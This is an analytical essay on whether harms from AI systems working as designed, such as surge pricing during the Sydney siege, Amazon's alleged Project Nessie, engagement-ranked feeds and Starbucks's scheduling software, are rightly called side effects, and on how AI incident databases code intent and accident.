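On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's software raised fares to as much as four times the normal level, with a minimum fare of 100 Australian dollars. Uber at first defended the increase as a way to bring more drivers into the area. Later that day, after a public outcry, it made rides out of the centre free and promised refunds to people who had already paid. It later apologised for not stopping surge pricing at once.

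Surge pricing raises fares automatically when requests outnumber drivers. To see why a company might want this, suppose in the demand example that 80 people normally take a ride at a price of 20, and that one day only 40 cars are available, each still costing 20 to run.

| | Riders' surplus | Drivers' and Uber's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at 20, and luck decides who rides | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
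| Price rises to 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

The higher price increases the total by 800 because the cars go to the people who would pay the most. It may also attract more drivers, which would help riders further, but the table doesn't include this effect. This efficiency defence is fairly good on an ordinary Saturday night. The price of 60 equals the sellers' joint-profit price earlier, but here it reflects a shortage of cars.

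In an emergency the defence is much weaker. What people will pay to escape depends on their wealth as well as the danger they are in, so the 40 who get a car may not be the 40 who need it most. Drivers may not want to go near a siege at any price. If high fares keep people in the area, those people may get in the way of the police, which would be an externality in the ordinary sense.

Of the pricing harms considered here, Uber's extra charge to people fleeing a gunman is the closest to a true side effect. The software responded to requests and available cars but did not account for the reason for the requests. This omission was also a misspecification, since Uber presumably did not want to be known for such charges. Correcting it would cost the company little, because emergencies are rare and it could still charge more on busy nights, whereas correcting the overcharge from collusion would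 be expensive.

The fit is imperfect, however, because the software was supposed to raise fares, and only the circumstances made the increase objectionable. The problem was also foreseeable, since Uber had agreed with New York's attorney general five months earlier to cap its prices there during emergencies. Somebody at the company therefore knew about the risk, even if the people running the service in Sydney did not. The higher fares look less accidental during the hours when Uber defended them than in the first few minutes. Uber eventually apologized and gave refunds, but no court ruled on what anyone at the company knew.

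### Prices meant to make competitors raise theirs

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon, partly over an algorithm that Amazon called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Amazon used the algorithm to predict which products other online shops would make more expensive if Amazon did so first, then raised those prices and kept them high once the other shops had followed. It also alleges that Amazon earned more than $1 billion this way and switched the algorithm off during major sales, when outsiders were paying more attention to its prices.

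Suppose Amazon sells 60 units of a toy and other shops sell 40. Amazon adds $5 to the price, the other shops do the same, and everyone buys as before. Amazon's customers pay Amazon an extra $300, and the other shops' customers pay those shops an extra $200. The latter customers have no dealings with Amazon over the toy, so they are third parties to its decision, and nobody compensates them.

On the FTC's account, this harm was not incidental, although it looks like an externality. The plan works only if the other shops also raise their prices, because otherwise Amazon's customers can leave for a cheaper seller. The other shops' higher prices are thus a means to Amazon's profit, and Mishan, who limited externalities to unintended by-products, would have excluded the case. The harm is not a clear side effect either, because the algorithm takes competitors' predicted reactions into account when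 it selects products.

Amazon could reply that it gained nothing from the $200 and would have been at least as well off if the other shops had raised their prices and sold nothing. This reply raises the closeness problem again, and it seems weak to the extent that a higher price at a shop and a higher bill for its customers are nearly the same thing.

Amazon's actual defence is that the FTC has misunderstood the tool, which the company says was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. It also says the project ran on a limited set of products for a few years, did not work as intended and ended long ago.

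The two accounts imply different baselines. If shops that copy each other's prices have pushed the price in the demand example down to 10, they lose 10 on every sale. Customers pay more when the price returns to 20, but that only restores the competitive price. If the price was already 20 and the algorithm led every shop to charge 30, customers pay 10 more than they would in a competitive market. The algorithm might follow the same steps in both cases, so evidence about costs and earlier prices should matter more than the code.

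The allegations have not yet gone to trial. Amazon and the FTC have been arguing over whether the trial should begin in late March 2027 or later, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

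## Is "side effect" the wrong name when the objective works as designed?

Most of the systems behind these harms did what their owners wanted. The feeds kept people watching and the pricing agents earned more. Critics of the term "side effect" object that it suggests a mistake where nobody made one. Their case comes down to a short argument:

1. In AI safety, a side effect is a kind of accident.
2. An accident requires a gap between what the designer wanted and what happened.
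3. A firm that wants engagement or profit, and gets it, has no such gap.
4. So the harm that comes with the engagement or profit is not a side effect.

If the argument is right, the engineer's usual remedy, a better objective, is not one that the firm will seek.

Amodei and colleagues make the first two claims, saying that in an accident the system "produced harmful and unexpected results", and the critics add the third.

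### The two versions of Mark

Korinek and Balwit tell two stories about Mark, in which the same recommendation model causes the same polarisation. Mark is dismayed in one story and carries on in the other. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps: the operator works out a goal, the operator conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into actions. The dismayed Mark fails at the first step. His system received the goal of maximising engagement and carried it out, but he had not considered what else he cared about. In another example, Tim fails at the second step when he tells his phone to "call Jon" late at night and wakes his boss instead of his brother. All three steps succeed for the Mark who carries on.

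The argument therefore seems to fit the second Mark, but its third claim is too broad. The owner of the box-moving robot wanted the box moved and got it, but the broken vase was still an accident, so getting what one asked for does not rule out a gap. The second Mark is different because he apparently would have chosen the same model even if he had known what it would do. The third claim should be that a firm has no gap if it would have made the same choice knowing about the harm.

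This version also removes an oddity in the stories. The two Marks are in the same position until they learn of the polarisation, so it would be strange if Mark's reaction in June decided whether the harm in January was an accident. It makes more sense to treat his reaction as evidence of what he would have chosen in January, though the evidence is imperfect because withdrawing a successful product is harder than never launching it.

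A third Mark, whom Korinek and Balwit do not describe, is dismayed by the harm and carries on anyway. He may be the most common of the three. In the running example, the firm earns 3 more by moving from ranking A to ranking B, and other people lose 9. If the firm gives those losses a weight of 0.2, B is worth 13 − 1.8 = 11.2 to it, and A is worth 10. The firm sincerely regrets the harm but keeps B, so there is no gap between what it wants and what the system does.

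Suppose the firm can also choose a ranking C, which earns 12.5 and costs other people only 2 compared with A. C is worth 12.1 to this firm, more than B, but a system that counts only revenue still picks B. The system's objective is now misspecified by the firm's own standard, and the firm would welcome a correction. Whether there is a gap between the objective and what the firm wants therefore depends partly on which alternatives are available. Facebook's managers may have been in this position when they approved only some of the corrections that staff proposed to the 2018 feed.

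### The assumption of a well-meaning designer

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of Amodei and colleagues' categories with real cases. They object that the usual discussion of side effects assumes "benevolent designer intent". They point out that the reward that benefits a system's owner is sometimes inherently harmful to another group. People who control a system can choose its priorities, and sometimes do so knowing that others will suffer.

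Raji and Dobbe's main example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, and some subscribers brought a class action. They had a legal case because American law protects video records unusually strongly. Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest after the lawsuit, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have been as willing to compromise without that pressure. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, which carried less legal risk and had not yet meaningfully changed what companies did. Meta's later agreement to set default time limits for teenagers fits their view, since it was part of a legal settlement.

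The Netflix case is an awkward example of a side effect, however, because people, rather than an AI system, exposed the records in order to build a better system. Raji and Dobbe see this as a second fault in the framework, which covers what an agent does but leaves out what its makers do to produce it, such as paying people badly to label disturbing images. The complaint is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether designers mean well.

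Two of their other cases concern cars. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and this driver was looking at a phone. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, investigators found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot and that the car had no effective way of keeping him engaged.

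Raji and Dobbe say that both products were in effect being tested on public roads, where people should have expected them to fail. But neither company wanted a fatal crash, so the results did differ from their wishes. These cases are better evidence that a company can foresee a type of accident and still have one.

### Whether a side effect has to be a surprise

Some safety engineers define accidents in a way that includes expected harms. Nancy Leveson, in a passage that Ladkin quotes, defines an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". The Tempe crash clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether a harm that a firm tolerates does, because "undesired" could mean only that the firm does not want the harm, or that it minds the harm enough to pay to remove it.

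Amodei and colleagues also use the term more loosely than the argument requires. In one passage they write of wanting to avoid "unanticipated side effects", and the adjective would be redundant if every side effect were unanticipated. Their description of side effects mentions only aspects of the environment that the objective ignores. They discuss side effects under the heading of accidents, but that is a matter of how they organised their paper.

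In medicine, a side effect can be fully expected. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient to lose hair, and both of them call the hair loss a side effect. Nobody thinks the doctor made a mistake. But the comparison is too favorable to the platform, because the patient receives the benefit as well as the harm and has usually agreed to the treatment. Under ranking B, the firm receives the extra revenue while the hostility falls on non-users. The medical use of the term may also suggest that somebody weighed the harm on the sufferer's behalf, which is not true of the feed.

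Requiring side effects to be unexpected also creates a practical problem. Korinek and Balwit observe that an operator may have too little incentive to find out what harm its system does. Suppose two firms use ranking B, and only one runs an experiment that reveals the hostility. If side effects had to be unexpected, only the firm that didn't run the experiment would have one. Yet non-users lose 5 in both cases, and an engineer trying to prevent the loss would face the same problem at either firm.

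The argument's first claim is therefore false if "side effect" has its technical meaning. Critics can still reply that the term makes many people think of an accident, which is a point about what speakers imply by using it.

### Whose wishes count

Others accept that an accident requires a gap between the objective and what the firm wants, and they try to find one. Engagement may be a poor measure even of what the firm wants. Suppose ranking A earns 10 a week per user and 1% of users leave each week. Each user then brings in 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 in total. Ranking B earns 13 a week per user, but if 1.5% of users leave each week, each brings in only about 867. B is worth more than A only if its weekly losses stay below 1.3%. A firm that chose B because it looked only at weekly revenue would be harming itself, so it would want a better objective.

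It is hard to say how often real platforms make this mistake. They can count departures, so a well-run company probably corrects a large error of this kind fairly quickly, though lawsuits that arrive ten years later are easier to overlook.

Correcting the mistake also helps only people whose losses eventually cost the firm something. A ranking D might earn 12 a week and please users as much as A, so that 1% leave, but still cost non-users 5. Each user would then bring in 1,200, more than under A or B. A firm that took departures into account would choose D, and non-users would be no better off. This reply may therefore show that the users' loss is a misspecification, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying the same of the non-users' loss.

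A gap can also exist for one person at a company and not for another. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but acknowledge that different parties may do these things. An engineer who hoped that a feed would help friends talk to each other may be appalled by what it does, while the owner is content with the revenue. The Facebook data scientists who warned of "unhealthy side effects" may have described the change accurately from their own point of view, but they could not correct the objective without their managers' consent. The remedy depends on the wishes of whoever has authority over the objective, so it makes sense to treat the deploying firm as the principal.

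The most ambitious reply is to treat society as the principal. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which society has complete preferences over what the system could do, and builds and runs the system itself. In that case, social alignment is a case of direct alignment, and Mark's model is misspecified regardless of what he thinks of it.

Korinek and Balwit don't expect anyone to achieve this ideal. As Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, so voting may produce no consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore rely on comparisons about which people broadly agree. In the running example, even ranking A lacks unanimous support, because the firm's owners prefer B. But Korinek and Balwit accept near-universal agreement, so A would presumably still win. People might disagree more about a real feed, since some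 regard fierce political argument as healthy.

A more serious difficulty is that almost any harmful machine is misspecified from society's point of view. That includes a burglar's lock-picking robot, though nobody would say the burglar had made a design error. If "misspecified" covers both that robot and one that breaks its owner's vase, the term no longer helps anyone tell who will cooperate in fixing the problem.

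Still, one advantage of treating society as the principal is that a better objective can be a remedy even if the firm doesn't want one, as long as somebody else can insist on it. The argument from design is right that the firm won't adopt one voluntarily, but Korinek and Balwit propose that society should impose some norms directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who operate them. For example, a rule that a lending system must be unbiased restricts what a company that cares only about profit can do, and regulators can check an algorithm for bias more easily than they could check individual loan officers.

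### The claim that there are only effects

Some writers would drop the term. John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, says there are no side effects, only effects. On this view, people call the effects they wanted main effects and the unwelcome ones side effects, but the effects themselves don't differ in kind. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, quotes a similar remark by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who took the term to mean "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". Meadows uses it to introduce a warning about system diagrams, in which a cloud marks where a flow begins or ends and where the modeller has stopped asking questions. She warns that many surprises come from what the clouds leave out.

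Sterman and Hardin are right about the environment. Ranking B causes the neighbours' hostility as much as it causes the longer sessions, and the hostility is just as real even though the firm's accounts don't include it.

But an optimising system has a boundary that does not depend on how anyone describes it. The system would still choose B if B caused twice as much hostility, but not if B's sessions became much shorter. Anyone who wants to predict or change the system's choices needs to know which effects it responds to. The objection is stronger against human planners, who seldom write down their objectives in full and can revise them after seeing the results.

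### The purpose of a system

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in systems), coined the saying "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes a fuller version. Beer thought that a good observer infers a system's purpose from its actions, and that there is no point in claiming that the purpose is something the system "consistently fails to do". If the saying is literally true, polarisation is one of the purposes of a feed that polarises people, and "side effect" is the wrong name for it.

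Many people read the saying as advice. nelhage (2025) quotes a speech in which Beer called it "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than attributing good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends assuming at first that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce. This advice is useful when a platform advertises its feed as a way to bring people together but ranks content only by viewing time. But observers who can read the reward, as anyone can in Kuaishou's published report, have less need to infer the objective from the results.

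In April 2025, Scott Alexander criticized the saying "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but that this is not their purpose. Similarly, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure as many as it can. His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, describes an imaginary government department whose job is to emit carbon dioxide, though people sometimes ride motorcycles along its pipes. He argued that because this department and the bus system both move people and pollute, we need a word such as "purpose" to explain how the two systems differ.

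Alexander also argued that a claim about purpose should predict something. If the hospital's cure rate were about to rise to 70%, its managers would dismiss anyone who proposed bringing it back to 66%. By the same test, the purpose of a feed is viewing rather than hostility, because a firm would gladly adopt a change that increased only viewing but would have no reason to adopt one that increased only hostility.

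Aashish Reddy, one of the readers Alexander answered, defended the saying in a separate essay, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*. Reddy says that people have goals, while systems have purposes. An organisation's founders, leaders and staff may all want different things, so we often can't infer its purpose from their goals. Reddy thinks the saying works best when a bad outcome comes from an organisation's incentives and structure, which it could change, and works badly when the task itself is hard, like curing cancer.

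The feed seems to meet Reddy's condition, because the firm could switch to ranking A tomorrow. But Reddy also connects a system's purpose with the problem it solves and the implicit justification for keeping it. The firm sticks with ranking B because B earns 3 more, and would do so for the same reason even if B made nobody hostile. So even on Reddy's account, hostility does not seem to be a purpose of the feed, unless the hostility itself brings in money.

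A commenter on Astral Codex Ten distinguishes a thing's intended function from a function that "was selected for by a quasi-Darwinian process". Training a recommender is a process of this kind because it keeps whatever raises the score. Provoking viewers can therefore become a function of the ranking, and calling it a side effect would then be misleading. That objection doesn't apply to the effect on the neighbours, which played no part in the selection.

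Several defenders of the saying seem to have used it to mean that people who keep a system going after they know what it does have accepted the results. One of them retold a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, he gets another cat from the shelter, so in practice he is feeding shelter cats to coyotes. That isn't his purpose, but after the third or fourth cat he can no longer call it an accident. Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that calling such effects part of the purpose dilutes the word. He is probably right, and saying that people "accepted" the effects criticizes them without making a doubtful claim about their motives.

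### What a speaker implies

The term has three possible meanings here, and they give different answers for some of the cases discussed so far.

| Harm | The system's objective leaves it out | The owner neither seeks it nor uses it as a means | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks its owner's vase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polarisation that dismays Mark, who would not have chosen it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
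| Polarisation that Mark knows about and keeps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hostility that a firm spreads, through a feed that maximises viewing, to sell its stress-relief app | Yes | No | No |
| The extra amount that colluding sellers charge | No | No | No |

A harm can still be a side effect when the system works as designed. The first two columns give the engineer's and the philosopher's senses of the term, and both apply to a feed that works as designed and polarises people as a by-product. If the owner knows about the harm and keeps it, only the third sense stops applying. The overcharge is not a side effect in any sense, but only because it is part of the objective.

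So an owner who calls the polarisation a side effect may be telling the truth and still mislead people, because listeners are likely to assume that the owner did not expect the harm and wants to be rid of it. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, describe a similar problem with the phrase "unintended consequences". In a story based on several of their own conversations, a scholar raises the risks of a city-wide traffic control system, such as mass surveillance and hacking. An enthusiast for the system replies, "There are always unintended consequences", and treats the matter as closed.

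Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase "unintended consequences" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers mostly replaced his word with "unintended", as though the two meant the same, and so lost sight of harms that people anticipate but do not intend. Calling a harm unintended lets designers acknowledge it while suggesting that nobody could have dealt with it. Merton also described people so concerned with an immediate result that they don't consider other consequences, a description that fits a team rewarded for watch time.

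The implication of "side effect" depends on who is speaking. An engineer who reports a side effect to managers is usually asking them to correct it. In a company's public statement, the same words can sound like an excuse, especially if managers had received the engineer's report a year earlier. The company can avoid this by writing "a known side effect" or "a side effect that the company accepted", much as Critch and Russell use the term when they define willful indifference.

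Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, suggested a test based on the doctrine of double effect: if the system could do the good without the bad, would it happily switch? Alexander found the test interesting but worried that an organisation may have no single answer. A charity's board might gladly help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not. The test is also easy to pass, since most firms would stop causing a harm that earned them nothing. Asking how much a firm would pay to make the switch reveals more.

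## How incident records code these harms

Outsiders can rarely find out how much a firm would pay to stop a harm. People who record AI harms work mostly from news reports, court filings and official notices, but many of them have to decide whether a harm was intentional.

### What an incident database records

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in November 2020, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors attach one or more published reports to each incident and name the alleged developer and deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. They decide whether AI was involved by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

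The entries are public allegations, and Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database does not decide whether each claim is true. They tell editors to use words such as "allegedly" where facts are in dispute, and usually to leave their own view of anyone's intent out of the description. They also warn against hindsight bias, in which an editor treats a later verdict or disclosure as proof that the risk was obvious all along. Editors should therefore track what people knew at each stage, but the notes where they could record this are optional.

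The basic record has fields for who built the system, who used it and who was hurt, but not for what the deployer knew. Other groups have added their own classifications, some of which cover intent, but they have not always classified every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with harm classifications from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

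### Harm by design and integration harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), CSET's most detailed account of how AI systems cause harm, distinguishes six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Intentional |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system, against the developer's intentions | Intentional |
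| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes a system do harm | Intentional |
| AI failures | A system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results | Unintentional |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising a system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Unintentional |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm as an unintended consequence of its setting | Unintentional |

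Hoffmann derived the mechanisms by tracing the events that led from each system's deployment to the harm in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied. CSET had not picked those incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the categories on a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of the incidents in this sample, more than any other mechanism.

The system can do exactly what its owner wanted in both harm by design and integration harm. The two categories differ only in intent, so a coder needs to know what happened inside the firm to choose between them.

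Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include apps that make fake nude images of real people, and weapons. A less obvious example is self-preferencing by online marketplaces. Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products over competitors'.

Self-preferencing fits the definition less well than a weapon does. Under the intention test of Ward and colleagues, the marketplace intends to sell more of its own products. It would be just as satisfied if the extra buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, in which case its competitors would lose nothing. In practice, many of those buyers would have bought from a competitor, so the marketplace's gain and the competitor's loss are nearly the same event. This is the closeness problem again, and Hoffmann in effect resolves it by treating the competitor's loss as intended.

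One example of integration harm also concerns Amazon. Auditors searched its shop for popular vaccine terms and found that products containing misinformation appeared above accurate ones. Shoppers who interacted with the misleading products then saw more of them on their homepages. The algorithms were promoting popular and relevant products, as Amazon intended. A shopper misled this way is Amazon's counterparty, but if she refuses a vaccine and infects someone as a result, that person is a third party.

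The other main example is a scheduling system at Starbucks that assigned shifts based on how busy each store was predicted to be. Workers' hours varied widely from week to week, and they often got short notice of their shifts. Hoffmann writes that Starbucks failed to consider its staff's needs but probably did not deploy the system to cause them hardship.

Integration harm also includes cases where the deployer would have reason to want the problem corrected. Chicago's police adopted a gunshot detection system that sent officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest. The police presumably wanted to answer those calls quickly, so the harm was a failure by their own standards. Starbucks, by contrast, was saving money. Both cases are coded as integration harm, although an impact assessment might be enough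 to change the police's minds but not Starbucks's.

### The rule for doubtful cases

Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and reckless disregard to deliberate harm. When a case could be either harm by design or integration harm, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

As a result, coders classify many accepted harms as accidents, at least until internal documents emerge. For example, before the Wall Street Journal described Facebook's internal memos about its 2018 feed change in 2021, a coder applying the rule would have called any resulting hostility an integration harm.

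Suppose that 100 doubtful incidents consist of 60 accidents, 30 accepted harms and 10 intended ones, and that documents showing what the firm knew or intended emerge for one in five of the accepted and intended harms. A coder who follows the rule will file 92 incidents as unintentional, including 32 that were not accidents. The error also favours firms that avoid investigating their products, because they have no damaging research to leak.

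Even good documents may not settle whether a harm was intentional. If they show that managers knew of the harm and tolerated it, the firm did not build the system to cause harm, but the harm was hardly an accident. A coder who can choose only between intentional and accidental has to misdescribe it. Hoffmann suggests that future work could divide intent into finer categories.

There is still a good case for the rule, because outsiders seldom see a firm's deliberations and many entries rest on a few news reports. If a coder presumed intent instead, the same 100 incidents could lead to 60 false accusations, many against named companies. The coder could mark the 92 undocumented cases as "unclear", which is more honest but gives no guidance on how to prevent similar harms.

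The usual remedy for integration harm, which Hoffmann recommends, is for deployers to assess a system's likely impact and consult the people affected before they adopt it. This could also reduce the need for the rule, because a firm that has done so will find it harder to claim later that it did not foresee the harm.

### Other fields for intent and failure

An earlier CSET taxonomy did have an "unclear" option. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as "deliberate or expected". The last label applies when the system acted roughly as at least one of the people responsible expected. Taken literally, it covers any feed that maximises viewing time as planned, even if no one foresaw the harm.

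MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded most of them by cause. It classes a risk as intentional if it results from an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. An accepted harm is expected by definition, so it should count as intentional here, much as it does for lawyers who recognise oblique intent. The repository classed 35% of the coded risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures count risks that researchers have described, so they do not show how often each kind occurs.

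A related project, the MIT incident tracker, uses language models to apply the same categories to real incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The rise may not reflect a change in firms' conduct, because incidents involving image, voice and video generators grew to about half of the total over roughly the same period, and many of these presumably involved scammers or people making fake images. The intent field does not show whose intent it describes, and a separate field lists the main cause only as human, AI or other. A scammer's plan and a firm's decision to tolerate scams can therefore receive the same code.

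The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the coding in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then settled their disagreements. On the questions about cause, which include intent, all eight models tested matched the agreed answers more often than the two people initially matched each other. This is some evidence that the coding is consistent, although 10 incidents are very few. The people and the models also read the same public reports, so their agreement does not show that they were right about what a company knew.

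The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records technical causes rather than intent. Pittaras and McGregor designed it so that experts could infer why a system went wrong even when public reports lack technical detail (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Coders mark each cause as "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable. The most common known cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is generalisation failure (68 incidents), in which a system typically does badly on cases unlike those it learned from.

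The taxonomy defines both known and potential causes as contributing to a failure of the AI system, so it has no place for a system that did not fail. For a feed that works as designed, a coder must either leave the field blank or record the owner's choice of objective as a technical fault. Pittaras and McGregor allow coders to add new causes, but an entry such as "objective ignores non-users" would still appear in a list of failures. This limit is reasonable for a tool meant to help engineers, but the list would mislead readers who took it for a complete account of why AI systems do harm. Pittaras and McGregor plan to add perspectives from fields such as ethics and AI governance.

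The Starbucks case shows how far the schemes can diverge:

| Scheme | Code for the Starbucks scheduler |
|---|---|
| CSET's earlier taxonomy | Intent unclear |
| MIT categories, applied by a language model | Intentional, with AI as the main cause |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Unintentional, as an integration harm |
| GMF | A known technical failure, "underspecification" |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 10* includes the first two codes, and another copy of that record includes the fourth. These differences probably come more from the definitions than from any disagreement about what happened in the stores.

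### The Starbucks scheduler in separate fields

An incident record could replace a single label with separate fields for what the objective left out, who was hurt and how they were related to the firm, what the firm knew and when, and how good the evidence is. These four fields are an illustration, not an established scheme.

Much of the evidence comes from The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014), which followed Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego who earned $9 an hour. She rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the week began. One weekend she was due to work until 11 p.m. on Friday and start again at 4 a.m. on Saturday. The scheduling software, supplied by Kronos, used sales patterns and other data to determine which workers each store needed and when.

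According to Hoffmann, the tool put cost savings ahead of workers' need for predictable schedules and incomes. But the objective did include some of the workers' losses, because it counted their lost wages as savings. Suppose a manager sends a barista home three hours early because sales are slow. The barista loses $27 in wages and Starbucks saves the same $27, so the loss is a means to the saving, like an overcharge. If she has also paid a babysitter $20 for those hours, that $20 is a side effect, because Starbucks gains nothing from it.

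The database lists Starbucks employees as the harmed party. They are counterparties and could in principle bargain or leave, though one employee, Navarro, feared that asking for steadier hours would get her fewer of them. Her four-year-old son and the aunt who looked after him are third parties. The aunt felt that the schedule was holding her family captive, and Navarro eventually moved out, partly because of the resulting friction. The family's losses are an externality in the narrow sense, but the record does not list them separately.

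**What the firm knew, and when.** This field needs dates, because the answer changes.

| Period | Public evidence | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2014 | Little about what senior managers knew | Unknown |
| August 2014 | The New York Times publishes its report | Aware of the complaints |
| 2015 | A survey of workers finds that Starbucks is not keeping its commitment to predictable schedules, and an executive urges store managers to "go the extra mile" | Aware, and responding at least in part |
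| 2016 | Starbucks says its scheduling has improved | Aware, with the remaining harm in dispute |

On this evidence, the harm may have begun as an oversight, but Starbucks knew about it by 2015. Whether the company accepted the remaining harm depends on how hard it tried to fix the problem, and an executive's letter is not enough to establish that.

Several named workers described similar problems, so it is fairly clear that erratic schedules hurt some people, but less clear how much the software contributed. One barista in Atlanta said that managers blamed the software when she complained, but they may have found it a convenient excuse. A better test would compare schedules before and after stores adopted it. It is also uncertain whether Starbucks used Kronos's software. The New York Times named Kronos as the supplier, but according to one version of the database record, Starbucks would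 neither confirm nor deny using it. Under CSET's earlier taxonomy, the harm was rated "negligible", meaning a minor and easily remedied inconvenience, which is hard to reconcile with Navarro's account.

With separate fields, new evidence changes only the entries it concerns. If a 2013 memo showed that senior managers had known about the problem, a coder would revise the first row on knowledge and leave the rest alone. With a single label, the coder might change the whole incident from "unintentional" to "intentional", even though the workers' losses and the software had not changed.

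The disadvantage is that coders would have to make more judgements, often with little evidence. In the MIT test, the two reviewers' initial agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Coders might agree no more closely on what a firm knew, and for many incidents they would have to enter "unknown".

### Harms that rarely become incidents

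Better fields cannot help with harms that never enter the database. Suppose pricing software adds 50 cents to a $50 tank of petrol. A driver who fills up every week loses $26 a year and probably never notices, but a million such drivers lose $26 million. Journalists are unlikely to report on any single purchase, so the loss may never be recorded as an incident.

The rules for inclusion also make such cases harder to record. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, CSET counts something as AI harm only if an identifiable entity suffered harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Atherton and McGregor tell editors assessing pricing claims to look for a bounded deployment and traceable transactions, which a class action may provide. They classify a source that reports only a statistical pattern as an "issue", their term for a hazard or concern without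 a qualifying event. The study of German petrol stations would probably count as an issue, even if its evidence is strong.

Severity ratings have the same gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. Hoffmann gives other examples that rarely appear as separate incidents, including the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

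News coverage distorts the record further, because a spectacular failure or a deepfake scandal makes a better story than a system that works as intended. Hoffmann thinks integration harm may be underrepresented for this reason. The 89 failures in the sample of 200 are therefore poor evidence that broken systems do more harm than working ones.
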